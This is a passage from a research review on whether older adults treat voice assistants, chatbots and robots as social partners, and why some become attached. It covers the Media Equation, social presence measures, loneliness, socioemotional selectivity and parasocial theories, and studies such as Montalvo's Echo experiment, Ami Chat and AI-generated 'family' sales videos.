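To test the questionnaire, Harms and Biocca had 240 students get to know a stranger for about five minutes, in the same room, by instant messenger or by video. The stranger was working for the researchers. Students who met in person gave higher ratings on four of the six subscales, including co-presence (5.11 against 4.51 for the other two groups combined). Video did no better than text on any subscale, and text did better on two, understanding each other's messages (4.46 against 4.08) and emotions (4.82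 against 4.42).

This is the reverse of what the 1976 theory predicts, and Harms and Biocca acknowledged that either the theory or their measure might be at fault. A simpler explanation may be that over 95% of the students had used instant messaging before, while most were new to the video software. If unfamiliar equipment reduces presence, it could also do so for older people trying a chatbot for the first time.

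Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Oh and colleagues reviewed 152 studies and decided against combining their results statistically because the measures varied so much. *Reframing Social Presence for Human-Robot Interaction* describes a similar problem in research on robots, where definitions are inconsistent.

### Acting socially and feeling company

Social presence theory adds a description of what people feel to the Media Equation's predictions about what they do. Researchers therefore test for mindless responses by watching how people behave, but mostly have to measure presence by asking people what they felt.

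Social responses and a sense of presence can each occur without the other. The Stanford students were polite to a computer that only displayed text. Nobody measured their sense of company, but it can't have been strong. Conversely, a man living alone might keep the radio on all day for the presenter's voice and feel less alone, yet never speak to it. An observer would see no social response, though his answers to a presence questionnaire might well show some presence.

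Heyselaar's failure to replicate the politeness result is therefore not evidence that people no longer experience machines as company. A high presence score also does not confirm that they treat machines as they treat other people.

### A daughter's voice

An 80-year-old woman might phone her daughter in the morning, video-call her in the afternoon, and talk in the evening to an AI that uses her daughter's voice. She would know that it is an AI.

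The Media Equation adds little to the first two conversations, in which the machine is only a channel between two people. Short, Williams and Christie would expect more presence in the video call because it adds the daughter's face, but the evidence is mixed. In the review by Oh and colleagues, adding video to sound increased presence in only four of nine studies, and in two of those four the participants were doing something visual. The picture may therefore help more when the daughter is holding up new curtains than when they are gossiping about a neighbour.

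The 1976 theory doesn't cover the evening conversation, since the medium doesn't connect the mother to anyone. The Media Equation now applies for the first time. A human voice is a strong social cue, so she may well ask the AI about its day and wish it goodnight. What she feels falls under Lee's definition, but the voice doesn't fit neatly into either of Lee's categories because it belongs to a real person who isn't speaking. McStay, a researcher at Bangor University, writes about "ghostbots", AI systems that recreate particular people, and describes presence as something that moves us without our noticing. A daughter's voice could easily affect her mother in this way, even if the mother knows where it comes from.

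Suppose that after each conversation she rates four of Harms and Biocca's statements from 1 to 7. The ratings here are invented.

| Statement | Telephone | Video call | AI with the daughter's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| My partner caught my attention | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| My partner remained focused on me | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| My partner could tell how I felt | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| My partner reciprocated my actions | 5 | 5 | 4 |
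| Average | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The daughter was cooking during the telephone call and kept breaking off, so her mother gave her a 3 for staying focused. The AI never broke off and got a 7. This makes up for its lower ratings elsewhere, so the two conversations get the same overall score, even though only one was with a person.

Knowing that the partner is artificial doesn't necessarily prevent a sense of social presence. Oh and colleagues found 12 studies that compared people who believed a person controlled a virtual character with people who believed a program did. In half of the studies, those who believed a person was in control felt more presence, at least under some conditions, and in the other half the belief made no difference.

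The questionnaire measures only the mother's experience. Her scores may record that experience well, but they cannot show whether anyone else had one. Only the first two conversations involved human-to-human presence, and the daughter knows that her mother has been sleeping badly only after those two.

A presence score also doesn't measure attachment, because presence ends with the interaction and attachment shows most clearly when the partner is missing. Worrell was heartbroken during the power cut, when there was no interaction to rate.

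### Presence with artificial partners

Several experiments have measured presence with partners that people knew were artificial. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, tested whether humanlike cues increase presence when an on-screen label identifies the speaker as AI. They randomly assigned 536 people in China to one of two videos about sleep problems. Both videos carried the label and paused now and then for the viewer to choose a response. In one, a stylised 3D figure stood with its arms at its sides and went straight into the information. In the other, a more lifelike presenter greeted viewers, introduced itself as an AI, spoke to them directly and gestured.

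The second version produced higher presence ratings. The choice of video accounted for 22.6% of the variation in them (a standardised effect of 0.475, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.55). So humanlike cues can increase presence even when people have been told what they are watching. Since both groups saw the label, the experiment can't show whether the label itself reduced presence. It also can't show which cue raised the ratings, because the two videos differed in appearance, gestures, wording and length.

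The livelier presenter had no direct effect on how much people trusted the health information (−0.04, with an interval that included zero). People who felt more presence tended to find the presenter more credible, and those who found it credible tended to trust the information. But participants gave all these ratings at the same time, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. The study also provides little evidence about older adults, because only 142 participants were 36 or over and Huo and colleagues did not record how many were over 60.

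Another experiment dealt more directly with loneliness, though its participants judged the companion's value for other people. In the United States, 106 students with an average age of 25 watched edited scenes from the TV series *Black Mirror*, in which a lonely woman gets an AI companion called Ash. Sixty of them watched scenes in which Ash was only a voice on her phone, and the other 46 watched scenes in which it had a lifelike human body. They then rated Ash's social presence and warmth, as well as how useful such a companion would be to lonely people, and said whether they would recommend one to them.

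Giving Ash a body did not, on its own, change how useful students considered it or how ready they were to recommend it. Students who felt more presence from Ash rated it higher on both, but only when it was a disembodied voice. For each point of presence on a seven-point scale, the increase in rated usefulness was about half a point larger for the voice than for the Ash with a body. Warmth had no such effect. Presence may have mattered only for the voice because listeners fill in what they can't see and imagine the voice's owner favourably.

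This is encouraging for makers of voice companions, but it is weak evidence about lonely people. The students watched an actor in a drama and never talked to an AI. The researchers also measured presence but didn't vary it, so students who already liked the idea of an AI companion may have rated Ash highly on everything.

Only Montalvo's (2017) undergraduate thesis at the University of Central Florida, *Real Loneliness and Artificial Companionship*, compared younger and older people using a real device. The 40 younger participants were aged 18 to 48, with an average age of 21, and the 44 older participants were aged 52 to 87, with an average of 70. Each participant read 20 scripted lines to an Amazon Echo, including "Alexa, I'm feeling sad", and then spent 15 minutes alone with it, talking about whatever they liked. They rated its presence from 1 to 5 on a version of Harms and Biocca's questionnaire.

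The average was 3.53, a little above the midpoint. People rated attention fairly high (4.05) and the sharing of emotions low (2.62). Neither hiding the device nor calling it "Alexa" instead of "Amazon Echo" made a difference to the overall score. In interviews afterwards, about two-thirds said they did not see the device as a social companion.

The two age groups did not differ in overall presence. Montalvo did find a small gap between the over-65s and everyone else (3.43 against 3.59), but he reported it only after finding no difference between the planned groups. Similarly, of the seven studies of age in the review by Oh and colleagues, five found no relationship with presence and two found that older people felt less of it.

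Montalvo's groups differed much more in their ratings of how well they and the Echo understood each other. The older adults averaged 3.48 and the younger ones 4.03, a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. Montalvo suspected a usability problem, because people had to learn how to phrase requests before the 2017 Echo could handle them. Systems built on language models handle loosely worded speech far better, so the gap may well be smaller today. If poor mutual understanding was lowering the older group's presence scores, those scores would rise too.

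The low score for shared emotions is harder to interpret because one of the questionnaire's statements was "When I was happy, Alexa tended to be happy". Someone who takes this literally and is sure that Alexa is never happy has to disagree, however much she enjoyed the conversation, which lowers her presence score. The questionnaire therefore partly measures what people believe about machines, as well as how much company they felt.

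Montalvo hoped to learn whether the Echo could be a companion to lonely older people, but he could not tell because only three of his 84 participants scored as lonely, and only one of those was an older adult. He had recruited many of the older group from an educational programme, where they had presumably already found company. Lonelier people may respond differently, since in one study that Oh and colleagues reviewed, they felt more social presence with a robot than less lonely people did.

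## Do older adults treat conversational machines as social partners?

In Montalvo's experiment with 84 people, older participants felt about as much presence from an Amazon Echo as younger ones did. This fits Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds to machines alike. But a single experiment of this size cannot rule out Heyselaar's view that the response fades with novelty, or Gambino and colleagues' view that people gradually learn separate scripts for machines. Larger age comparisons help, as do studies that put a device in older people's homes for weeks.

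### Who finds machines more humanlike?

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, with 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77. Participants clicked through 20 ready-made questions, such as whether to take the medication Topamax with Tylenol, and read ready-made answers from what looked like a language model. Half also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. The system called itself "I" for half of the participants and "the system" for the rest. Participants then rated the system on five scales, including machine-like to human-like and unconscious to conscious, for a total score out of 25.

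Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) stood out for its low score, 1.1 points below the overall average, while Baby Boomers (58 to 77) scored about half a point above it. The gap of 1.6 points out of 25 is small, and scores didn't rise steadily with age. Millennials, the second-youngest group, scored as high as the Boomers, although their lead over the average was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for education, ethnicity and gender.

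The voice raised scores slightly, and Cohn and colleagues found no evidence that this effect varied with age. The word "I" made no difference. The Media Equation is a claim about how people respond to cues, so the voice's similar effect across ages supports it better than the overall scores do.

Older people found the system humanlike but did not simply trust its answers. Baby Boomers rated the answers as less accurate than average, even though the researchers had chosen only accurate ones. Older participants were also more likely than younger ones to say they would check its health and medication answers elsewhere.

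Ratings of a robot showed a similar age difference. Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and colleagues (2022), in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Robotic Referential Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 377 people through Spanish universities. Participants followed video instructions from Pepper, a humanoid robot, to make sandwiches on a computer screen. Those aged 65 and over rated Pepper as more humanlike and warmer than adults under 45 did. The older group was also less familiar with Pepper, and the researchers suspected that novelty explained the difference better than age.

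Other research, however, suggests that older adults anthropomorphize less than younger adults. Dacey and Coane (2023), in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, cite a meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues of studies on robots and chatbots, which found that anthropomorphism fell with age. In Dacey and Coane's first experiment, adults aged 60 to 96 scored lower than students on a standard anthropomorphism questionnaire (39.8 versus 53.2).

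Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers asked. Cohn and colleagues asked people how a particular system seemed just after they had used it. Dacey and Coane used a questionnaire about the world in general, with items such as "To what extent does a car have free will?" An 80-year-old can find a synthetic voice quite natural and still be certain that no machine has a will. Reeves and Nass always insisted that people's impressions of a machine could differ from their beliefs about it.

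The studies also differed in the machines they used and in participants' experience with them. Everyone in Cohn and colleagues' study had used voice technology before, whereas Pepper was less familiar to the older participants than to the younger ones. A meta-analysis that averages over robots and chatbots can hide opposite patterns for different machines. The comparison group matters too. If Cohn and colleagues had compared Baby Boomers only with Millennials, they would have found almost no difference.

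### What people do when a robot looks at the cheese

The Media Equation is mainly about behaviour, and the sandwich task measured both behaviour and opinions, which participants gave as ratings. Pepper named one ingredient at a time, and participants clicked on it among the sixteen arranged around the robot. In one version Pepper always faced the camera, and in the other it turned its head towards each ingredient as it spoke, as a person might.

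| Age group | How humanlike (1 to 5) | How warm (1 to 5) | Time saved per ingredient when Pepper looked at it | Increase in humanlike rating when Pepper looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 44 | 2.21 | 2.16 | 0.70 seconds | 0.37 |
| 45 to 64 | 2.76 | 2.47 | 0.36 seconds | 0.32 |
| 65 to 88 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.43 seconds | 0.09 |

The oldest group found Pepper the most humanlike but gained much less from its gaze than the youngest did, and their opinion of the robot barely changed when it started looking at things. People follow other people's gaze less readily as they age. If older adults respond less to Pepper's gaze for the same reason, they are treating it much as they would treat a person, which would be consistent with the Media Equation. But Morillo-Mendez and colleagues did not include a non-social pointer, such as a moving arrow, so some of the benefit may have come from the movement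 alone.

About half of the oldest group said afterwards that they had noticed no difference between the two versions of the robot. Across all ages, the people who said this were still faster when Pepper turned its head. Following a robot's gaze without noticing the movement is close to what Nass and Moon meant by a mindless response. But the question came at the end, so some participants may have noticed the movement and forgotten it.

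Dacey and Coane also tested an automatic response, but to animals. Participants saw a happy-looking or sad-looking animal for half a second, then classified a word as positive or negative. Older adults were more accurate when the animal's expression matched the word, while the match made no reliable difference for students. So the group that scored lower on the questionnaire showed the stronger automatic response, the reverse of what happened with Pepper. This contrast may not be dependable, because when Dacey and Coane repeated the test online using only primates, both age groups showed the effect and their questionnaire scores no longer differed.

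*The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* (Yueh, Lin and Lin, 2026) describes a game in which older people could show good manners towards robots. The 53 participants in Taiwan, aged 65 to 85 and mostly women, each played with two small humanoid robots. On each turn, a player performed an action such as nodding or flapping and then named who would go next. One robot picked the participant about three-quarters of the time. The other picked the participant only a quarter of the time and otherwise picked the first robot.

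The older participants gave more turns to the robot that left them out (6.4 on average, against 5.3 for the other), whereas university students in an earlier experiment had favoured the robot that included them. When asked about their choices, the older participants talked about fairness. "I designated blue to make it fair," one of them said. This makes sense because the robot that included them mostly chose them, so the other robot was getting few turns.

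These players applied a rule of human play to machines, which is some of the best evidence that older adults treat robots as social partners. But they did so consciously rather than mindlessly. They could say exactly what they were doing and why, whereas the Stanford students in the politeness experiments denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Some players may have thought that the game required everyone to have a go, without supposing that a robot minds being left out. A version in which people share turns between two numbered boxes would help to show whether they were responding to the robots socially or just following what they took to be the rules.

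### Living with an Echo

A smart speaker stays in the home long after a laboratory game would have ended. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019), in *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"*, asked whether older adults see a voice assistant as an object or a social companion. They found that people shift between the two. The phrases in the title mark the ends of this range, and a person need not settle at either. A researcher who asks only once may therefore get an answer that would have been different later that day.

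For *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) installed Echo Dots in the homes of 13 people in the American Midwest who lived alone and had never used a voice assistant. Their average age was 76. After eight weeks, all 13 described the device mainly as a helpful tool. Eleven had made it part of their daily routine, mostly for alarms, reminders, timers, music, the weather and shopping lists. Twelve said it had not changed their sense of social connection.

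Most of them still liked having it around. Twelve appreciated what Tang and colleagues call its quiet presence, which could be a "good morning", a joke or a voice in an otherwise silent house. One participant said hello to it when coming in and called these exchanges "signs of life". The same person once asked it to say something good, heard about land in Rhode Island becoming a conservancy, and felt better. Several called the device "she", including one who had hoped for "more of a person feeling" and was disappointed.

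The Media Equation is consistent with people greeting a machine and calling it "she" while insisting that it is a tool. It doesn't predict that they will want the machine's company. These 13 people were courteous to the Echo but fairly clear that they didn't regard it as a companion.

Their complaints suggest why. The Echo often needed exact wording. One woman learned to say "turn off the alarm" because "cancel the alarm" deleted her recurring alarm. When she asked how to spell "puree", she got "parade". Others wanted to go back and forth on a subject, but the device could not keep track of what they had just said. Greeting people also leads them to expect a conversation. The participant whose words gave the paper its title wanted to reply to a personal greeting, but by then the Echo had stopped listening.

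So the study is good evidence about a speaker that handles one command at a time, but weaker evidence about older adults' attitude to machines in general, because a device that could hold a conversation would have removed the most common objection. The study also had only 13 volunteers, all white and 12 of them women, so it cannot establish how common any of these reactions are. They were recruited from senior centres, where people have at least one regular source of company, and this may have made it easier for them to do without Alexa's company.

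### Ami Chat, or closeness without human likeness

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built Ami Chat, a chatbot for older Singaporeans, on a large language model. They have since renamed it Ami-Go, and the retired banker Brenda Lam talks to it every week. It takes spoken input and replies aloud in short, colloquial phrases. It has large buttons and appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'*, from Asia Research News, reports that the team invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to try it, then asked how willing they would be to use a social chatbot in daily life.

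To find out what distinguished willing people from unwilling ones, the researchers started with the Senior Technology Acceptance Model, which links older people's adoption of a technology to practical factors such as how easy it seems to use and how healthy they are. These factors explained 26% of the variance in willingness, meaning that predictions based on them would have 26% less total squared error than guessing the average for everyone.

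The team then added three social measures:

- Anthropomorphism is how humanlike the chatbot seemed.
- Authenticity is how genuine and responsive it felt.
- AI social interaction intensity is how closely the exchange resembled a conversation with a friend.

Together these explained a further 27% of the variance, so practical and social considerations mattered about equally, and 47% remained unexplained. People were most willing to use the chatbot when they felt confident and supported in doing so, when it seemed authentic, and when the conversation felt reciprocal and close. Someone who judges a chatbot partly by whether it feels like talking to a friend is judging it, at least in part, as a social partner.

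By contrast, people who found Ami Chat more humanlike were less willing to use a chatbot once the researchers controlled for the closeness of the interaction. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out this condition, which changes the meaning of the finding.

Suppose, as an invented example, that willingness to use a chatbot equals 1, plus 0.9 times closeness, minus 0.2 times human likeness, with closeness and human likeness each rated from 1 to 7. Mrs Tan rates the chatbot 5 on both, so her willingness is 4.5. Mrs Lim also rates closeness 5 but human likeness only 3, so her willingness is 4.9. Mr Goh rates both 2, so his is 2.4. Mrs Tan is far more willing than Mr Goh, even though she finds the chatbot far more humanlike, because she feels closer to it. The negative effect of human likeness shows only when she is compared with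 Mrs Lim, who feels equally close to the chatbot.

The result suggests that human likeness helps little unless it makes the conversation feel closer, and may put people off if it doesn't. It doesn't show that older people avoid humanlike chatbots. "Being socially engaging is not the same as being human-like," said Yow Wei Quin, who led the research. Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier pilot, *Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, in which 32 people aged 66 to 85 used Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. Closeness was associated with more willingness to use it, and human likeness with less.

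This fits poorly with the idea, which many designers have taken from the Media Equation, that every extra human cue brings more engagement. It fits better with the original politeness experiment, in which the computer had hardly any human features beyond seeming to respond. A chatbot that replies warmly to what a person has just said may need few other human features.

Some human features do help, though. Yueh and colleagues' robots had screens for faces, and the older players accepted a robot more readily when it looked happy than when it looked unhappy (4.45 against 4.12 on a five-point scale). The Ami Chat team showed everyone the same cartoon woman, so its results concern differences in how people saw her. They can't show whether a plainer face would make older people more willing to use the chatbot, less willing, or neither.

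The direction of cause is also uncertain. People who already liked the idea of a social chatbot may have been more willing to judge it authentic. All of them reported first impressions after a single session, and people often don't act on an intention to use something. People who rated their own health less positively were keener on the chatbot, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with life. They might benefit most from a companion, but might also find it hardest to keep using one.

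### Tool, pet, carer or warden

The Echo and Ami Chat studies were both, in effect, about whether a machine is company or not. Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, allow for more than two answers. They interviewed 13 people in Britain, aged 60 to 70, who were trying out assistants in a simulated smart home shown on a panoramic screen around them. Each person tried two of four assistants: a disembodied voice called House, an Alexa speaker, a robotic cat called Kitty and a humanoid robot called Ziggy.

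All four could tell participants whether they had taken their asthma medication and call for help after a fall. They also spoke up unprompted, to remind someone of a doctor's appointment or to make less welcome comments about how often the person had been to the toilet. Since the functions were identical, differences in how people reacted had to come from the machine's form or from the people themselves.

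Pemberton and colleagues sorted the reactions into four roles, according to how much of a relationship the person would tolerate and how much autonomy was involved. A tool is valued only for its usefulness. A pet provides company and comfort. A carer gives both emotional support and practical help. A warden watches over someone who feels no attachment to it.

Ziggy, a robot, had the most human cues and divided people the most. Alice, who was 70, called it "a remote carer" with her best interests at heart. Peter found it "creepy", and Sarah called it "threatening because you don't know what he's going to do". Jenny, who lives alone, preferred Ziggy to the disembodied House because the robot gave her "a sense of having someone else there".

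Some machines fit more than one role. Kitty was both a pet and a carer, and Ziggy was both a carer and a warden. This overlap is a weakness if designers are meant to use the framework to decide what to build, but it is consistent with Pradhan and colleagues' finding that one person can move between categories, and with Lombard and Xu's view that the same cues will affect people differently. However, the interviews are weak evidence about isolated older people. No participant was over 70, several still had jobs, most lived with someone, and each session lasted a little over an hour.

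The pet is the most interesting of the four roles for the Media Equation, because people treat a pet as a social partner but not as a person. A woman can talk to her cat, worry about it and miss it without expecting it to remember her sister's name or feeling rude when she shuts it out of the bedroom. Anthony Niemiec can tell ElliQ to leave him alone for a while, which would be harder to say to a guest. Pemberton and colleagues also cite interviews by Coghlan and others in which older adults preferred robots as tools or pets to robots as friends or assistants, because those roles better preserved their dignity and independence. Reeves and Nass may have been right that people respond to machines socially, but too quick to assume that the social rules people apply to machines always come from dealing with other people.

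### Which prediction fits best

Learned scripts fit this evidence best, though not by a wide margin. The clearest support comes from Tang and colleagues' participants, who started by talking to the Echo as they would to a person and found that this did not work. Seven of them then learned to reword their requests, and so began to form a script for talking to a machine. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* (Wang and Lo, 2025) offers another clue. In this study, 160 people in Taiwan chatted for five days with a system built on GPT-3. Some got replies almost at once, while others waited between 10 and 60 seconds.

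Young adults aged 18 to 23 were less satisfied when the chatbot delayed its replies, with an average score of 3.29 out of 7 compared with 4.11 for instant replies. Among those aged 56 to 81, satisfaction was slightly higher with the delay (4.20 against 3.89). Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer delayed replies, but a difference of 0.3 could easily arise by chance in groups of 47 and 36, and the older adults' intention to keep using the chatbot was no higher with the delay (4.64 against 4.73). A safer conclusion is that they didn't mind waiting. People who grew up with instant software may take a pause as a fault, while those who learned to converse with people may find it normal, though slower reading would produce the same result.

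Older people may also be more likely to expect human manners from a machine. In Tewari and Lindgren (2022), *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, 20 people aged 23 to 72 watched recordings of human-robot conversations that went wrong. The older and middle-aged viewers emphasised empathy and social norms, while the younger viewers paid more attention to the robot's gaze, its response time and the length of its remarks. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that older viewers were applying scripts for people while younger viewers had scripts for devices.

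The original theory has more support than Heyselaar's failed replication might suggest. A voice made a language model seem slightly more humanlike to people of every age, and participants followed Pepper's gaze even when they reported no difference between the robots. But Generation Z's low ratings are hard to explain with the theory, and it doesn't explain why a delay would put off younger people but not older ones.

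Novelty could explain why older people found Pepper so humanlike, but it doesn't easily explain why Millennials, who have used digital assistants for years, rated a language model as highly as Baby Boomers did. Interest in the Echo also didn't fade over eight weeks, and one woman said she had only got into using it in the last few weeks. She was talking mainly about its usefulness, though, and none of these researchers tracked a social response for long enough to see whether it declined.

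Nearly all of this evidence is what older people said about machines, the kind of evidence Reeves and Nass trusted least. Cohn and colleagues collected ratings from 1,485 people but did not measure their behaviour towards the system. Among the experiments with machines, only the sandwich task timed a response too quick for much reflection, and it used a video of a robot. Yueh and colleagues measured behaviour by counting turns, but the players had thought about those turns. Dacey and Coane tested automatic responses, but they used pictures of animals. It is still unknown whether an 80-year-old is automatically polite to a chatbot, as the Stanford students were to their computer.

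## Why do some isolated older adults become attached?

The Media Equation describes a response that everyone shares and that never changes, so it cannot explain why people differ or why a bond grows. When Pemberton and colleagues introduced people to the robot Ziggy, Peter found it creepy, while Jenny liked the sense of company. The Media Equation can explain at most why Jan Worrell answered ElliQ at all, not why she turned down its first jokes and only later came home from yoga with news for it.

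Four other theories may explain the rest. They attribute attachment to loneliness, to a sense that time is running out, to repeated comfort and to familiarity. Each makes testable predictions.

### Loneliness as a motive

In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that three things make people more likely to anthropomorphize an object. The first is that the object reminds them of people, for example by talking or having a face. The second is the wish to understand or predict what it will do, which is why someone may accuse a car of refusing to start. The third is a lack of connection with other people. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says lonely people look for social contact much as hungry people look for food.

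The social cues that Reeves and Nass studied affect only one factor in the three-factor theory, how much an object reminds users of people. The other two, loneliness and the wish to predict what the object will do, vary between users, so the theory can explain why two people respond differently to the same robot. All three factors can apply when ElliQ asks a widow how she slept, because it has a voice, it spoke without warning, and nobody else may have asked her that for weeks.

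If the theory is right, lonelier people should anthropomorphize more, and feeling connected to someone should make people anthropomorphize less. Early results supported both predictions. In the three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), Epley, Akalis and colleagues found that chronically lonely people saw more human qualities in gadgets, and that inducing loneliness had similar effects on how people saw pets and on their belief in beings such as God. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016), Bartz and colleagues again found the link between loneliness and anthropomorphizing gadgets, such as an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper, in 178 people. They also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphize less.

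The largest test, however, found little or no link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) reported a preregistered survey of 885 Americans. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, called the result a non-replication. John Protzko, who reviewed the study, pointed out that participants saw few human qualities in anything they rated. He also expected critics to blame the gadgets, which dated from the original study, but added that the same critics could have said a study with newer gadgets was not a replication.

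A chatbot that asks about someone's day gives a lonely person far more reason to see it as human than an alarm clock does, so the theory could fail for gadgets and still hold for AI companions. But the evidence from robots doesn't clearly support it either. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others saw robots as more human, not less.

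Part of the confusion may come from mixing up loneliness and isolation. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* measured both in 217 adults. Lonelier people anthropomorphized more at the time of the study (standardized coefficient 0.21), but people with more social ties also anthropomorphized more overall (0.29), largely because of how they remembered treating objects as children. The theory is about feeling a lack of connection, so it predicts that someone like Broadbent, who misses company despite daily visitors, is more likely to grow fond of a machine than someone content with very few contacts.

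Xiao and colleagues did find support for a different part of the theory. The less control people thought they had over a gadget, the more human it seemed. This fits the idea that people explain things they can't predict by attributing intentions to them. If the finding also holds for AI companions, ElliQ may seem more like a person because it speaks unprompted, even to owners who aren't lonely.

### A shorter future

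The psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory holds that people's social goals depend on how much time they feel they have left, rather than on their age. *Taking time seriously* (Carstensen, Isaacowitz and Charles, 1999) argues that people seek social contact either to learn things or to manage their emotions. When the future seems long, they favour learning, for example by talking to strangers at a conference. When it seems short, they favour contact that is emotionally rewarding now. Older people usually have less time left, but younger people's goals change in the same way when something limits their time.

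The theory suggests how people can become lonelier without losing any friends. *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness* notes that people who see their future as limited expect more intimacy from their relationships. Relationships that used to satisfy them may no longer do so. A woman of 80 may find small talk at a lunch club less satisfying than she did at 60, and an AI companion that asks every evening how she feels may appeal to her more.

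However, the theory also gives a reason to expect older people to ignore AI companions. *A study on the relationship between technological affordance of age-appropriate smart wearable devices and the well-being of older adults* summarizes the theory as saying that people with limited time deepen the close relationships they already have instead of looking for new ones. We would then expect a woman with a living sister to call her sister, and an AI companion to appeal mainly to people like Worrell, who have few close relationships left nearby.

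If the theory is right, then among equally lonely people of the same age, those who feel that time is short should use a companion more for emotional conversation than for information, and should lose interest in it when someone close to them is available. If their sense of time makes no difference, the theory explains nothing that loneliness doesn't already explain. Surveys so far give the theory little support. In Rainie and Husser's data, companion users aged 45 and over showed fewer signs of attachment than younger users, who presumably expect to live longer. Differences in experience with chatbots could explain that result, but people clearly can become attached without feeling that time is short.

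The theory also has problems outside AI. *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) acknowledges several studies in which people who saw their future as more limited did not have better emotional well-being, and some in which they had worse.

### Comfort and familiarity

Psychologists developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, then extended it to adults. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, describe an attachment figure as both a safe haven, someone to turn to in distress, and a secure base, someone whose reliability makes it easier to go out and deal with the world. A bond forms as a person repeatedly turns to the same partner for comfort and gets it.

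Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *How AI Companionship Develops* that an AI companion is available at any hour and that users need not worry about annoying it. A man who lies awake at three in the morning may hesitate to ring his son but not to talk to ElliQ. If the conversation calms him, he is more likely to try it the next time. Attachment theory can therefore explain why a bond takes months, since it forms through repeated conversations like this.

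Attachment theory can also explain why some people become attached more readily than others, because people differ in attachment style. Those with an anxious style worry about losing the people they depend on. *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge, and two dimensions of product anthropomorphism* cites work by Kwok and colleagues in which people with a more anxious style tended to anthropomorphize more. The theory predicts that attachment to a companion will depend on how often it has comforted someone, not just on hours of use. The theory would be hard to defend if people who only asked ElliQ for the weather became just as attached as those who turned to it when they were upset.

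In Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's 1956 account of parasocial relationships, attachment doesn't require comfort on request. They described audiences who felt they knew radio and television performers, although the performers didn't know them. A viewer sees the same face and hears the same greeting every evening, and over time the presenter comes to feel like a friend.

Such a relationship also carries no risk of rejection, which may matter to lonely people. Zou and Huang (2026), in *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, cite research in which lonely people were warier of others face to face. They also cite Lim and Kim (2011), who found that lonelier older viewers of television shopping channels were more likely to respond to the hosts as if they knew them.

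Unlike a television host, an AI companion answers the person talking to it. If familiarity alone produces the bond, the answers shouldn't matter much, and people should become about as fond of a character who only talks at them. The study by Zou and Huang helps test this idea because its characters only talked at people.

### The family in the videos

In February and March 2026, Zou and Huang showed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 and over six videos, each about a minute long, from two accounts on the short-video platform WeChat Channels. The videos followed an AI-generated father, Jianguo, and his son, Xiaohai. The characters addressed viewers as family, expressed care for them, spoke of being lonely and asked for company. Jianguo then recommended nail clippers or tea, with a link to buy them. All the videos were labelled as AI-generated.

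Participants rated 24 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those on loneliness included "I feel I lack companionship". The others covered:

- Emotional appeal, or how far the viewer felt engaged and cared for.
- Human likeness, or how alive, real and natural the character seemed.
- Similarity, or how much the viewer had in common with the character.
- Social presence, which here included feeling close to the character and feeling that it was there with them.
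- Empathy, or understanding and sharing the character's emotions.
- Intention to buy what the character recommended.

The table gives the standardized coefficients that link the first four ratings to presence and empathy.

| | Social presence | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.363 | 0.244 |
| Human likeness | 0.190 | 0.081 (not significant) |
| Similarity | 0.128 | 0.286 |

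The 0.250 means that if two viewers gave the same ratings for emotional appeal, human likeness and similarity, but one was lonelier by one standard deviation, the model predicts that the lonelier viewer felt a quarter of a standard deviation more presence. Viewers who felt more presence (0.325) or empathy (0.410) also had a stronger intention to buy.

Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives the strength of the indirect link between loneliness and intention to buy. The link is 0.250 × 0.325, or 0.081, through presence and 0.279 × 0.410, or 0.114, through empathy, for a total of 0.195 standard deviations. One standard deviation of intention to buy was 0.73 points, so a viewer who was lonelier by one standard deviation would score about 0.14 points higher on the five-point scale. That difference is small for any one viewer, but it could still be worth money to an account with millions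 of viewers.

These figures do not show that loneliness caused anything, because Zou and Huang varied nothing and everyone watched the same six videos in the same order. "Human likeness" is only each viewer's impression of the same characters, whereas Huo and colleagues showed people different presenters in their experiment. To find out whether the family talk increases presence, researchers would have to show half the viewers a version without it.

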